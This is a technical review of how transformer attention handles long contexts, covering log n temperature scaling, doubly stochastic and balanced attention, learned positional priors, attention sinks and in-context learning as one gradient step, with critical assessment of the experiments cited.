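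The keys within t of the top key have a combined weight, relative to the top key's, of at least N(t)e^(−βt). If β is far above Λ, this bound is small at every gap, and Hayase and Karakida prove that the entropy goes to zero. If β is far below Λ, the difference between the two largest weights goes to zero, but attention may not be spread thin, since two nearly tied keys could share all the weight. Ruling this out also requires the number of keys at the gap that determines Λ to grow without limit.

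The earlier laws follow from different counts of competing keys. If the n − 1 competing keys all score Δ below the top key, Λ is (log n)/Δ. With Gaussian scores, the gaps between the highest scores shrink like 1/√log n, so Λ grows like √log n. For random keys on a sphere, the gaps shrink like n^(−2/(d−1)), and the count gives the rate that Bruno and colleagues found.

Hayase and Karakida also identify the rates at which existing methods scale attention scores with context length n. The Qwen models multiply scores by a factor proportional to log n once the context exceeds the training length. YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, multiplies both queries and keys by a factor that grows with log n, so its scaling of the scores grows with (log n)². Chen and colleagues present their log n result as a justification for YaRN, but their own summary of methods also lists YaRN's scaling as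 (log n)².

To test the theory, Hayase and Karakida let β grow like (log n)^ξ and looked for the best ξ. They ran Qwen-7B-Chat, an open model with a training length of 8,192 tokens, on longer passages from books and scientific papers. They then found which ξ gave the lowest perplexity. They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT with a separate learnable β for each context length up to 1,024, and fitted ξ to the learned values. In both cases, they compared the result with the growth of Λ in the models' attention scores.

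| Model | Best or learned ξ | ξ from counting rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat at 16,384 tokens | 2.5 | 2.31 to 2.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat at 32,768 tokens | 2.0 | 1.74 to 1.76 |
| GPT after 100,000 training steps | 0.35 to 0.42 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The count correctly puts the exponent above 1 for Qwen and below 1 for the small GPT, which is good evidence that no single exponent suits every model. The exact values are less reliable. The Qwen test tried ξ only in steps of 0.5, and because its multiplier equals 1 at the training length, ξ controls both the size of the correction and its rate of growth. At 32,768 tokens, ξ = 1 multiplies the scores by 1.15 and ξ = 2 by 1.33. The result shows that Qwen needed sharper attention than its default, but it is weak evidence about how β should grow over much longer contexts. The GPT result comes from one training run per dataset.

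Hayase and Karakida also checked Λ more directly, by setting β to multiples of it for each of Qwen's queries. The median largest weight was 0.15 to 0.20 at half of Λ, 0.40 to 0.45 at Λ, and 0.62 to 0.64 at one and a half times Λ. So attention does change from spread-out to concentrated around Λ, although gradually at these lengths. The measurements exclude the 7 to 9% of cases in which several keys tied exactly for the top score, because Λ is then infinite.

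### Tests in language models

In an early test on machine translation, *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) multiplied attention scores by log n and found no significant effect on BLEU when the training and test sentences had similar lengths. The scaling helped significantly when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and translated longer ones.

Nakanishi arrived at the log n multiplier by experiment. He trained a 162-million-parameter language model with a separate learnable multiplier for each context length up to 1,024, and the learned values closely followed a constant plus a multiple of log n. Nakanishi then trained models with s log n built in. Their training loss was only about 0.008 lower than with plain softmax, but their loss stayed low on texts up to about ten times the training length. They could also retrieve a seven-digit number hidden in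 texts of that length, while the plain model failed beyond short contexts. Adding a learnable constant to the multiplier gave the best training loss but worsened long-context performance.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. To reach the longer texts, Nakanishi changed a setting of the rotary position embeddings by a factor of 50 without further training. This change alone made the plain model worse, even on short texts. Switching a trained model to the new formula helped much less than training with it from the start.

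In *Scale-invariant Attention*, Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025) separate the effects of temperature and position more clearly. They trained 162-million-parameter models on 4,000-token contexts and tested them on contexts up to 16 times as long. Some models used standard rotary embeddings, and others used a partial version without the slowest rotations. For a retrieval test, they fine-tuned the models to find hidden numbers in 4,000-token texts.

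| Position method | Scaling of scores | Loss at 4,000 | Loss at 16,000 | Loss at 64,000 | Retrieval at 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rotary | Fixed | 3.261 | 3.936 | 5.260 | 0% |
| Standard rotary | log n | 3.260 | 3.273 | 3.378 | 6.4% |
| Partial rotary | Fixed | 3.260 | 3.984 | 5.735 | 0% |
| Partial rotary | log n | 3.256 | 3.262 | 3.317 | 93.9% |
| Partial rotary | By distance | 3.244 | 3.235 | 3.247 | 96.9% |

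With either position method, log n scaling prevents most of the rise in loss. Retrieval also needs the right position method, so dilution can't be the only reason models fail on long texts.

The last row is Anson and colleagues' own design. They noticed that log n scaling sharpens attention to near and distant tokens alike, so the most recent 100 tokens still receive a shrinking share of attention as the context grows. Their version multiplies the score of a token t places back by √(1 + 2 log(1 + t/10)) and then subtracts 2 log(1 + t/10). They derived this by assuming Gaussian scores and requiring the tokens 10 to 100 places back to receive about as much total weight as those 100 to 1,000 places back, and so on. The subtraction acts as a prior over positions and is one of several positional biases that can stop attention from spreading too thinly.

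Part of the benefit of log n scaling may come simply from sharper attention. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) compares three versions of a model that combines softmax attention with a kind of attention that takes less compute. Without extra scaling, the model retrieved hidden facts poorly in contexts beyond its training length. Multiplying all the scores by a constant 1.5 helped considerably, and a multiplier that grew with the logarithm of the position did best.

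Other methods make the temperature depend on the content. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, describes two. In one, a small network sets the temperature for each query, regardless of the context length. In the other, the input determines the exponent of log n. These methods are consistent with the finding that different models need different exponents, and they could also let retrieval heads sharpen their attention while other heads keep averaging.

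### What the optimisation reading adds

The transport problem explains attention fading as the result of an entropy bonus that grows with the number of keys. Under log n scaling, τ = c/log n for a constant c, and the entropy term in the objective becomes cH(p)/log n. Since log n is the highest entropy that n keys allow, the bonus now depends on entropy as a fraction of its maximum. This makes the scaling appealing to a designer who wants the same trade-off at every length.

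But the objective gives no reason to prefer relative entropy to ordinary entropy, and the exponents Hayase and Karakida measured are evidence against log n as a universal rule. The proofs of the scaling laws don't use the optimisation problem either. They work with the softmax denominator. The laws differ because the scores are distributed differently, and the transport problem takes that distribution as given. Hayase and Karakida acknowledge a similar limit in their own theory, since they measure the scores rather than derive them from a model's architecture, data or training.

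The Bayesian reading makes a more definite prediction, but the evidence goes against its simplest form. In the Gaussian model, the temperature is the variance of the noise that separates a query from its relevant key. If that noise is the same in long and short contexts, β should not depend on n. Yet when Nakanishi, and later Hayase and Karakida, let models learn β separately for each length, it rose with n. A different prior over positions would not explain this, because a prior adds a term to the scores and does not rescale them. The Gaussian model could fit this result only if queries matched their keys more precisely when there were more keys.

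## Training experiments that change the normalisation or the prior

Besides setting a temperature, the transport problem requires each query's weights to sum to one, leaves the total weight on each key unconstrained, and penalises weights for departing from an even spread. Researchers have trained models with each of these features changed, providing some evidence about which of them matter.

### Sinkhorn's algorithm by hand

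Suppose two queries share two keys. Exponentiating the scaled scores gives 8 and 1 for the first query and 2 and 1 for the second, so both queries favour key 1. Sinkhorn's algorithm divides each query's row by its sum, then each key's column by its sum, and repeats.

| Step | Query 1 | Query 2 | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentials | 8, 1 | 2, 1 | 10, 2 |
| Rescale rows | 0.889, 0.111 | 0.667, 0.333 | 1.556, 0.444 |
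| Rescale columns | 0.571, 0.250 | 0.429, 0.750 | 1, 1 |
| Rescale rows again | 0.696, 0.304 | 0.364, 0.636 | 1.059, 0.941 |
| Limit | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667 | 1, 1 |

The first rescaling of the rows is softmax, which gives key 1 a total weight of 1.556 and key 2 a total of 0.444. The remaining steps even out these totals. Query 2 ends up with most of its weight on key 2, even though its score for key 1 is higher, because key 1's score exceeds key 2's by a larger margin for query 1.

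We can check the limit directly. Multiplying a row or a column by a number doesn't change the ratio (8 × 1)/(1 × 2) = 4, because the number appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. If the limit has x on its diagonal and 1 − x elsewhere, then x²/(1 − x)² = 4, which gives x = 2/3.

Adding a constant to every query's score for one key multiplies that key's column by a number, so it doesn't change the limit either. Sander and colleagues prove this for matrices of any size. Dot products and squared distances therefore give the same doubly stochastic weights, so the preference for long keys that complicated the Gaussian derivation disappears. Also, no key can receive a lot of weight from every query, because the weights it receives always sum to one.

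### Balanced attention in models that read the whole input

Sander and colleagues tracked the column sums of the attention matrices in three ordinary transformers during training: an image classifier, a German–English translator and a classifier of 3D shapes. In all three, most of the column sums moved towards one, which led the researchers to propose building in the column constraint from the start.

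The finding is suggestive, but very different attention matrices can have column sums near one. The sums are exactly one both when every token attends equally to all tokens and when every token attends only to itself. The pattern also fails in large language models, where a single token often receives most of the attention weight.

The Sinkformer replaces softmax with an odd number of rescalings, so the last one always makes the rows sum to one. Three to five are usually enough and add little computing time. On a film-review task, an epoch of training took 4 minutes 22 seconds instead of 4 minutes 2 seconds.

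Shahbazi, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *ESPFormer*, replaced the repeated rescaling with sorting. Their method takes one coordinate of the query and key vectors, sorts the queries and the keys by it, and matches the lowest query with the lowest key, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. This is the optimal transport plan along that coordinate. The method repeats the matching for every coordinate and averages the results, with more weight on matchings that have a low total cost. Each matching is doubly stochastic, so the average is too. (During training, a smooth approximation to sorting lets gradients through.)

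The table shows their results alongside those for softmax and the Sinkformer. The translation scores are median BLEU after further training of a softmax model, and the other scores are average accuracies in percent.

| Task | Softmax | Sinkformer | ESPFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes, Set Transformer | 85.8 | 88.3 | 89.4 |
| 3D shapes, Point Cloud Transformer | 92.5 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 85.25 | 85.37 | 85.47 |
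| German–English translation | 34.61 | 34.61 | 34.64 |
| Cats or dogs, 10% of the training images | 57.25 | 69.56 | 71.49 |
| Cats or dogs, all the training images | 78.49 | 79.12 | 79.47 |

Most of the gains are below one point. The main exception is the image classifier trained on little data, where ESPFormer gained 14 points. But the Differential Transformer, which subtracts one set of softmax weights from another and has no constraint on the keys, scored 67.34 on the same test, so about 10 of the 14 points can be gained without balancing the keys.

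In the translation experiment, Shahbazi and colleagues also swapped balanced attention into the finished softmax model and tested it before the further training. BLEU fell only from 33.40 to 33.38. Sander and colleagues had made a similar swap in their own translator and lost 0.62 points. We would expect a small loss if ordinary attention in these models is already close to doubly stochastic, but it could also mean that translation quality doesn't depend much on the exact weights.

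In a larger test, Shahbazi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *LOTFormer*, compared several kinds of attention in a small image transformer, DeiT-Tiny, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Softmax reached an accuracy of 72.2%. Two doubly stochastic methods, the Sinkformer and ESPFormer, did worse, at 70.2% and 70.1%, but their own doubly stochastic method, LOTFormer, reached 74.8%. LOTFormer solves one entropic transport problem from the queries to a few learned intermediate points, or pivots, and another from the pivots to the keys. Combining the two plans gives a doubly stochastic matrix. The layer never has to write out this matrix, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of the input, rather than to the square of the length as in softmax attention.

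Their ablations, which remove or add one feature at a time, suggest that the column constraint was not the main source of the gain:

| Version of LOTFormer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Doubly stochastic weights for every token | 68.2 |
| Ordinary softmax for the summary token | 73.2 |
| Also a different scoring rule for the summary token | 73.6 |
| Also a convolution that mixes neighbouring patches | 74.8 |

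DeiT-Tiny gathers information about the whole image in one summary token. When attention is sharp, a doubly stochastic matrix approaches a one-to-one matching, which would leave the summary token with information from only one patch. Exempting the summary token from the doubly stochastic constraint raised accuracy by 5 points. The softmax baseline had no convolution, so a fairer comparison is between 73.6% and 72.2%.

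LOTFormer also did better than softmax on Long Range Arena, a set of five tasks with long inputs, averaging 60.6 against 58.1 without the convolution. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing, because LOTFormer also restricts attention by passing everything through a few pivots.

### Balancing the keys in a language model

All of these experiments applied the constraint to attention without a causal mask. With a mask, exact balance is useless, because the only doubly stochastic matrix the mask allows makes each token attend only to itself. A looser constraint can leak information about future tokens during training. Suppose a layer divides each key's weights by the total that the key receives from all the queries in a training text, including later ones. The query at position 8 depends on token 8, which the model has to predict at position 7. The weights at position 7 then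 contain information about token 8, and the loss falls because the model can use that information.

Lian avoids the leak by counting only the weight that a key has received so far. Let M_tj be the total weight on key j from all queries up to and including query t. The layer looks for weights that satisfy

p_tj ∝ exp(s_tj/τ) / M_tj^γ

where γ sets the strength of the balancing, and γ = 0 gives softmax. Since M_tj includes p_tj itself, the layer has to repeat the calculation until the weights settle. With γ = 1, Lian used 13 rounds.

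This rule favours recent tokens even when all the scores are equal, because it divides by M and older keys have had more time to accumulate weight. With equal scores, query i gives each of its keys a weight of 1/i, so by query t, key j has received 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/t. At query 1,000, key 10 has received about 4.7 and key 900 about 0.11.

Lian derives the exact pattern of attention weights for long contexts. With γ = 1 and equal scores, the weight on nearby keys falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their distance from the query. A key 1% of the way back from the query to the start of the context gets about 5.6 times the weight it would get under uniform attention, and a key 99% of the way back gets about a quarter of the uniform weight.

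To test the method, Lian trained language models with about 100 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, with three runs of each version. Lian set the pass marks for the main tests before any training.

| Attention | Loss at 1,024 tokens | Loss at 2,048 tokens | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.044 | 3.597 | 0.42 |
| Softmax with log n scaling | 3.046 | 3.446 | 0.45 |
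| Balanced, γ = 1/3 | 3.039 | 3.338 | 0.98 |
| Balanced, γ = 1 | 3.034 | 3.142 | 1.54 |
| Softmax with a learned distance bias | 3.025 | 3.015 | 0.62 |

At twice the training length, the balanced model's loss was 0.455 lower than the softmax model's, far more than the required 0.057. At the training length, its improvement was 0.0095, just short of the required 0.0100.

The last row matters most for the transport reading. In this version, Lian kept softmax and subtracted c log(1 + d) from each scaled score, where d is the distance to the key and each head learns its own c. This simple bias beat the balanced model at both lengths in every run, and each training step took 40% as long.

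The comparison with the distance bias was a follow-up with no pass mark set in advance, but several other results support it. Applying YaRN to the trained softmax and balanced models shrank the gap between them from 0.457 to 0.011. Adding balancing to a model that already had ALiBi's distance penalty made the loss slightly worse. In smaller models, Lian also removed the built-in preference for recent tokens by comparing each key's total with the total it would get from an even spread. At twice the training length, this version had a loss of 3.97, compared with 3.64 for softmax and 3.48 for the original balanced method.

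This last test is confounded because changing the target also changes the balancing in other ways. Distance explains only about a fifth of the variation in the correction that balancing applies to the scores, but the rest of that variation has no demonstrated benefit. Lian acknowledges that the experiments don't show any advantage from balancing itself.

### How quickly a distance bias has to grow

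When the scores are equal, Lian's distance bias gives weights proportional to (1 + d)^(−c). If c is above 1, the sum of these terms stays bounded as the context grows, so the most recent tokens keep a fixed share of the attention. If c is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit and their share shrinks towards zero. The same happens with the balanced method for any finite γ, because its weights decay too slowly for their sum to stay bounded.

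Models don't reliably learn a large enough c by themselves, because short training texts barely penalise a small one. Lian trained small models on texts of 512 tokens with different restrictions on c:

| Distance bias | Loss at the training length | Loss at 32 times the training length |
|---|---|---|
| c restricted to below 1 | 3.438 | 4.005 |
| c unrestricted | 3.439 | 3.888 |
| c restricted to above 1 | 3.444 | 3.430 |
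| ALiBi | 3.443 | 3.359 |

The four models perform almost equally well at the training length but very differently on long texts. ALiBi does best there, probably because its penalty grows linearly with distance rather than logarithmically.

Lian also changed the bias in 30 trained models, but only at distances longer than any in training. In every case, removing the decay at those distances raised the loss at the longest length tested, and adding decay lowered it. This is good evidence that the decay causes the improvement.

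However, a model can keep a low loss on long texts just by ignoring distant tokens that would otherwise disturb it, so low loss doesn't show that the model uses distant information. At four times the training length, Lian's larger models with ALiBi kept a low loss but found a hidden passkey only 15% of the time.

### A learned prior over positions

Litman and Guo add a positional bias through the KL term of the transport problem. Their method is called GOAT, for generalised optimal transport attention with trainable priors. Since the logarithm of the prior simply adds to the scaled score, designing a prior means choosing a function of the two positions. Up to a constant for each query, GOAT uses

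log π_ij = Σ_r [α_r cos(ω_r(i − j)) + β_r sin(ω_r(i − j))] + u(j)

The sum depends only on the distance between query i and key j. It is made of waves with fixed frequencies ω_r and learned amplitudes α_r and β_r, so it can favour some distances and suppress others. The second part, u(j), depends only on the key's position. It combines a learned slope, a small neural network and an optional bonus for the first token.

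GOAT also runs on existing fast attention software. The cosine of a difference splits into products, cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, and the sine splits in a similar way. GOAT can therefore store the factors as extra entries in the query and key vectors, so the usual dot product adds the log-prior to the score.

In an artificial task, each token was a mixture of a copy of the first token, a copy of the previous token and random noise. After training, the prior roughly matched this structure, with u(j) favouring the first position and the waves favouring a distance of one.

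Litman and Guo also trained two language models with 1.23 billion parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens. The models differed only in how they handled position. The table gives their perplexities on longer texts.

| Length of text | Rotary embeddings | GOAT |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 20.82 | 20.75 |
| 4,000 tokens | 28.53 | 21.04 |
| 8,000 tokens | 89.45 | 22.69 |
| 16,000 tokens | 417.43 | 24.77 |

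GOAT's stability is impressive, but the size of its gap over the rotary model mostly reflects a weak baseline, because the rotary model had no correction such as YaRN for longer texts. In Lian's 100-million-parameter models, plain rotary embeddings had a loss of 5.468 (perplexity about 237) at eight times the training length, and adding ALiBi's fixed penalty reduced it to 2.979 (perplexity about 20). ALiBi therefore closes a gap of similar size without learning anything about position.

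GOAT can reproduce ALiBi's penalty exactly through the learned slope in u(j). Adding λj to each key's score has the same effect as subtracting λ(i − j), because the two differ only by λi, which is the same for all of a query's keys and so doesn't change the softmax output. Litman and Guo offer an initialisation close to ALiBi as one option.

GOAT and ALiBi were compared directly in models with 125 million parameters. Both remained stable on texts up to 16 times the training length, and GOAT's perplexity at the training length was 1.55 points lower. GOAT also found hidden facts in long texts almost perfectly, while ALiBi did badly because its steepest heads penalise distant tokens too heavily. These results are better evidence for GOAT than the comparison with plain rotary embeddings, and suggest that a learned bias has advantages over a fixed one.

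### Attention sinks

In the 125-million-parameter model, GOAT's learned u(j) has a sharp spike at the first token. Ordinary language models also learn to give the first token a lot of weight, without a separate term for it. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that, in a typical prompt, Llama 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the marker that begins the text. Researchers call such a position an attention sink because it receives a lot of weight whatever the query.

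Xiao and colleagues, who introduced the term "attention sink", suggested that sinks arise because attention weights must sum to one. As *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) summarises their account, a head with nothing relevant to attend to puts its spare weight on a token where it does no harm.

Litman and Guo give an explanation based on the transport problem. If ω is the difference between the highest and lowest scaled scores, then every weight satisfies

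π_j exp(−ω) ≤ p_j ≤ π_j exp(ω)

If the prior gives the first token 0.6 and the scaled scores differ by at most 0.1, the first token's weight must lie between 0.54 and 0.66. As ω approaches zero, the weights approach the prior. Litman and Guo therefore describe sinks as the optimal default when the scores carry little information.

The theorem is correct but doesn't explain the sinks in ordinary transformers. These models have a uniform implicit prior, so the theorem predicts that attention will spread evenly when the scores carry little information. They have sinks because one key gets a high score from almost every query. Litman and Guo recognise this and argue that the model has to learn a very long key for the sink. But *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token's keys get high scores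 because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

The same study found that the first token's value vectors are also unusually short, so attending to it adds little to the output. The transport account doesn't explain this, because its objective doesn't include the values. Under that objective, an even spread over all the tokens would be just as good a default.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) shows why the values matter. In its task, each sequence begins with a marker, and one later token is a trigger. The model must output zero at every position except the trigger, where it must output the average of all the tokens so far except the marker.

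A softmax layer always outputs an average of values, so to output roughly zero it must attend to a token whose value is near zero. That token has to be the marker, because if the ordinary tokens had values near zero, the layer couldn't output their average at the trigger. Large values could in principle cancel instead, but Ran-Milo's proof rules this out. It shows that any one-layer softmax model with a small enough error must, with high probability, give the marker almost all the weight at every position except the trigger. In a deeper model, at least one layer must do this at some position.

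Real heads can behave similarly. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the first token, which has the shortest value vector, so the head does almost nothing.

They also suggest why a model would benefit from many idle heads. Attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes the token vectors hard to tell apart. Idle heads slow the mixing. To test the idea, they changed one word in Gemma's input, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors for other tokens changed. The change spread much further when they removed the marker at the start of the input. Removing the marker also gives the model an unusual input, which could explain part of the effect.

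Their theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They report the first pattern in the Llama 3.1 family and the second in models they trained themselves. In the largest Llama model, about 80% of the heads have a strong sink at the first token. Their theory fits well with Ran-Milo's proof, because it explains why idle heads are useful and the proof explains why a softmax head needs a sink to be idle.

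Sinks may not all arise in the same way, though. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce the sink in GPT-2 and reports that sinks also occur in other models that lack one or another of these components. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* reports that the sinks in the translation model NLLB-200 are language tags and punctuation marks, whatever their position. GOAT's prior depends only on position, so it could not represent a preference for punctuation.

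### Weights that need not sum to one

If sinks exist because the weights must sum to one, removing that rule should remove them. Ran-Milo tested this with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and divides the remaining scores by the number of tokens. One layer of ReLU attention can solve the trigger task exactly with no weight on the marker. In training, both the softmax and ReLU models learned the task, but only the softmax models developed strong sinks.

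Sigmoid attention also drops the rule, by computing each weight independently:

p_j = 1/(1 + exp(−s_j/τ))

For scores of 2, 1 and 0 with τ = 1, the sigmoid weights are 0.881, 0.731 and 0.5, which sum to about 2.11. If every score falls by 10, the softmax weights don't change, but the sigmoid weights all fall below 0.001. A sigmoid head can therefore produce a near-zero output without an attention sink.

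Both rules solve optimisation problems of their own. Sigmoid weights maximise

Σ_j [p_j s_j + τ h(p_j)], with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where each weight can take any value from 0 to 1, and h is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice. Setting the derivative to zero gives s_j = τ log(p_j/(1 − p_j)), which rearranges to the sigmoid formula. ReLU weights, before the division, maximise Σ_j (p_j s_j − p_j²/2) over non-negative weights. This is the sparsemax problem without the requirement that the weights sum to one.

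In Bayesian terms, softmax suits a model in which exactly one key is relevant, while sigmoid suits one in which each key may be relevant or not, independently of the others. A softmax head can represent the possibility that no key is relevant only if one of the keys stands for that possibility, and an attention sink can be read as such a key.

Gated attention keeps softmax but multiplies a head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the receiving token. A gate near zero turns the head off whatever its attention weights are. Ran-Milo notes that sinks do not appear in models with gated attention. The transport problem alone does not easily explain this, because gating leaves the softmax objective unchanged and a query with uninformative scores still needs a default. The absence of sinks makes sense if they exist to let a head do nothing, since the gate provides another way to do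 that.

### Bias or transport

GOAT's results can't confirm the transport reading, however good they are. Its formula adds a learned function of position to the scores, and an engineer could build the same model without knowing about optimal transport. The transport view also doesn't determine how to add the function. Litman and Guo treat position as a prior, which the temperature does not affect. Litman's earlier derivation of ALiBi treats distance as a transport cost, which the temperature divides along with the scores. Both choices solve a transport problem, but they behave differently if the temperature changes with context length.

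The column constraint is a better test, because it makes each weight depend on what the other queries attend to, which no fixed function of position can reproduce. However, the constraint also changes how sharp attention is. In the two-query example, it reduced query 1's larger weight from 0.889 to 0.667, and a higher temperature would do much the same. A convincing experiment would therefore compare balanced attention with both softmax at a carefully tuned temperature and a good positional bias.

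Whether a distance bias can replace balancing in image models is still an open question. Lian's theory depends on the causal mask, so the finding may not carry over to models without one. For language models, Lian suggests a more direct test by replacing a trained balanced model's correction for each key with the average correction at that distance. If the loss stayed the same, the benefit would come from distance alone.

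## Small models trained on tasks with a known optimal answer

Some researchers train a small transformer on an artificial task whose optimal answer they can calculate. They then compare the model's outputs and internal vectors with the optimal ones, whereas the training experiments compare models only with one another.

If someone finds weights that make a transformer carry out an algorithm, we know that the architecture can represent it. If a network trained from random weights ends up with the same algorithm, we also know that training can find it, at least on that task. We need evidence from language models to know what a large language model does with ordinary text.

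### Predictions that match Bayes' rule

Agarwal and colleagues used four tasks. One was the elimination task described earlier, in which each pair the network sees rules out one output. Another was filtering, or tracking a hidden state that keeps changing. Each filtering sequence comes from a new random process with five hidden states. At every step, the process moves to a new state and emits one of five symbols. The sequence starts with an encoding of the process's probabilities.

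The correct posterior comes from repeating one calculation for each symbol, starting each time from the previous result. Suppose there are two states with current probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the process stays in its current state 90% of the time. Before the next symbol is seen, the probabilities become 0.74 and 0.26. If that symbol is five times as likely in the first state as in the second, Bayes' rule then gives 0.934 and 0.066.

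The elimination transformer had 6 layers and 2.67 million parameters, and the filtering transformer had 9 layers and 2.68 million. The entropy of their predictions differed from the correct entropy by an average of 0.003 bits for elimination and 0.000075 bits for filtering. The filtering transformer was trained on 20 steps, and its error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 at 50. The error didn't jump after step 20 but rose smoothly, which suggests that the transformer had learned a rule it could keep applying.

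The other two tasks were linear regression and recall. In the recall task, the network sees 16 pairs of symbols and must give the partner of one of them. For three of the tasks, Agarwal and colleagues also compared the transformer with Mamba, with an older recurrent network called an LSTM, and with a plain feed-forward network of matched size that receives the whole context at once.

| Network | Elimination, error in bits | Filtering, error in bits | Recall, accuracy |
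|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with three abilities: accumulating evidence, updating beliefs about something that changes, and looking up stored items by content. They conclude that only the transformer has all three. The explanation fits the table, but with only one task for each ability, it is hard to tell apart from a description of the results. The table also shows that elimination doesn't require attention, since the LSTM did it about as well as the transformer.

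The transformer in the table has a filtering error about 650 times that of the 2.68-million-parameter transformer, although the two are almost the same size. Agarwal and colleagues explain that they optimised the more accurate one for the task. If tuning matters this much, an eightfold gap between the transformer and the LSTM is weak evidence of what an LSTM could achieve.

The feed-forward network's result on the elimination task is also suspiciously bad. If inputs never repeat, as described, a network that ignored the context and gave every output a probability of 1/20 would have an average error of only 1.11 bits. Either the test included repeated inputs, as some of the figures suggest, or the network trained badly.

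Two distributions can have the same entropy and still differ, so the researchers also compared the full distributions. For filtering, they report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities) of 0.018. These figures can't both be right, because Pinsker's inequality limits the average distance to about 0.007 when the average divergence is that small. Both figures are small, so the main finding probably holds, but the claimed precision is less certain.

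### What the parts of the network contribute

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest how the transformer does this. The keys in the first layer point in nearly perpendicular directions, which gives each candidate its own slot. In deeper layers, the queries line up with fewer and fewer keys. Late in training, the attention outputs spread out along a curve ordered by the entropy of the posterior, while the attention weights barely change. From this, they infer that the network first learns where to get information and then refines how precisely it represents its uncertainty.

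The best evidence for the role of attention comes from a filtering network with no attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at the training length, but 0.56 bits at 30 steps and 1.79 bits at 50 steps (the maximum entropy for five states is 2.32 bits). So attention in the late layers matters for continuing the calculation beyond the training length.

Linear readouts trained to recover the correct entropy from the network's internal vectors improved most at the feed-forward layers, which suggests that attention mainly fetches information and the feed-forward layers do most of the arithmetic. Removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold, so every layer matters. This doesn't show that each layer performs one stage of a Bayesian calculation, because removing a layer would damage many other networks too.

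The evidence about the keys is weak. In the elimination network, the average absolute cosine between keys was 0.052, compared with a reported 0.082 for random 192-dimensional vectors. (A cosine of 0 means two vectors are perpendicular.) But independent random vectors of that dimension should average about 0.058, so the keys are hardly closer to perpendicular than chance. In the filtering network, the keys averaged 0.061, which is higher than the 0.050 expected for random 256-dimensional vectors.

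The curve ordered by entropy is ambiguous too. In the elimination task, the correct entropy depends only on how many pairs have appeared, so ordering by entropy also orders by position.

The attention weights in this task also can't be the posterior, because the outputs that remain possible have not yet appeared as outputs and the network can't attend to them. A simple solution would be to attend to the outputs already used and have later layers lower their probabilities. The network's prediction can therefore match the posterior even though its attention weights do not, whereas in the hidden-variable derivations the weights are the posterior.

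### One step of gradient descent in one layer

Matching the optimal answer doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. A separate line of research proposes a specific algorithm for in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that the network fits a small model to the examples as it processes them.

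Suppose the prompt contains N examples, each with an input vector x_i and a number y_i, and the small model predicts w · x. Its squared-error loss is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ_i (w · x_i − y_i)²

Starting from w = 0, one gradient step with learning rate η gives w = (η/N) Σ_i y_i x_i. The prediction for a new input x is then

w · x = (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x)

This has the form of attention. The new input is the query, the example inputs are the keys and the example outputs are the values. But the weights are the scores multiplied by η/N, with no softmax. Researchers call this linear attention.

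For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow y = 2x, and a new input of 3, the scores are 3 and 6. The prediction is therefore (η/2)(2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 15η, and a learning rate η of 0.4 gives the correct answer, 6. Softmax attention with the same values would give a weighted average of 2 and 4, which can't reach 6.

The same layer also subtracts the updated model's prediction from each example's y_i. The next layer can then use the remaining error to take another gradient step.

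That construction shows what linear attention can represent. To find out what it learns, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on random regression problems, each with 10 examples and 10-dimensional inputs. The layer's predictions closely matched those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. On inputs larger than any in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. The matching weights are much stronger evidence of gradient descent than similar predictions alone, because they show which algorithm the layer implements.

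*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for a standard random regression task, the best possible layer of linear attention performs one gradient step, which explains why training ends at that solution. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies a more general version, in which a learned matrix multiplies the gradient to suit the distribution of inputs.

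Gradient descent and Bayesian inference can be compatible explanations of in-context learning, although *Context Collapse* (2026) lists them as separate theories. The proof about one gradient step shows that minimising the training loss moves the layer's predictor towards the Bayes-optimal one. Bayes' rule describes the optimal predictor, and the gradient step is the closest approximation to it that a single linear layer can compute.

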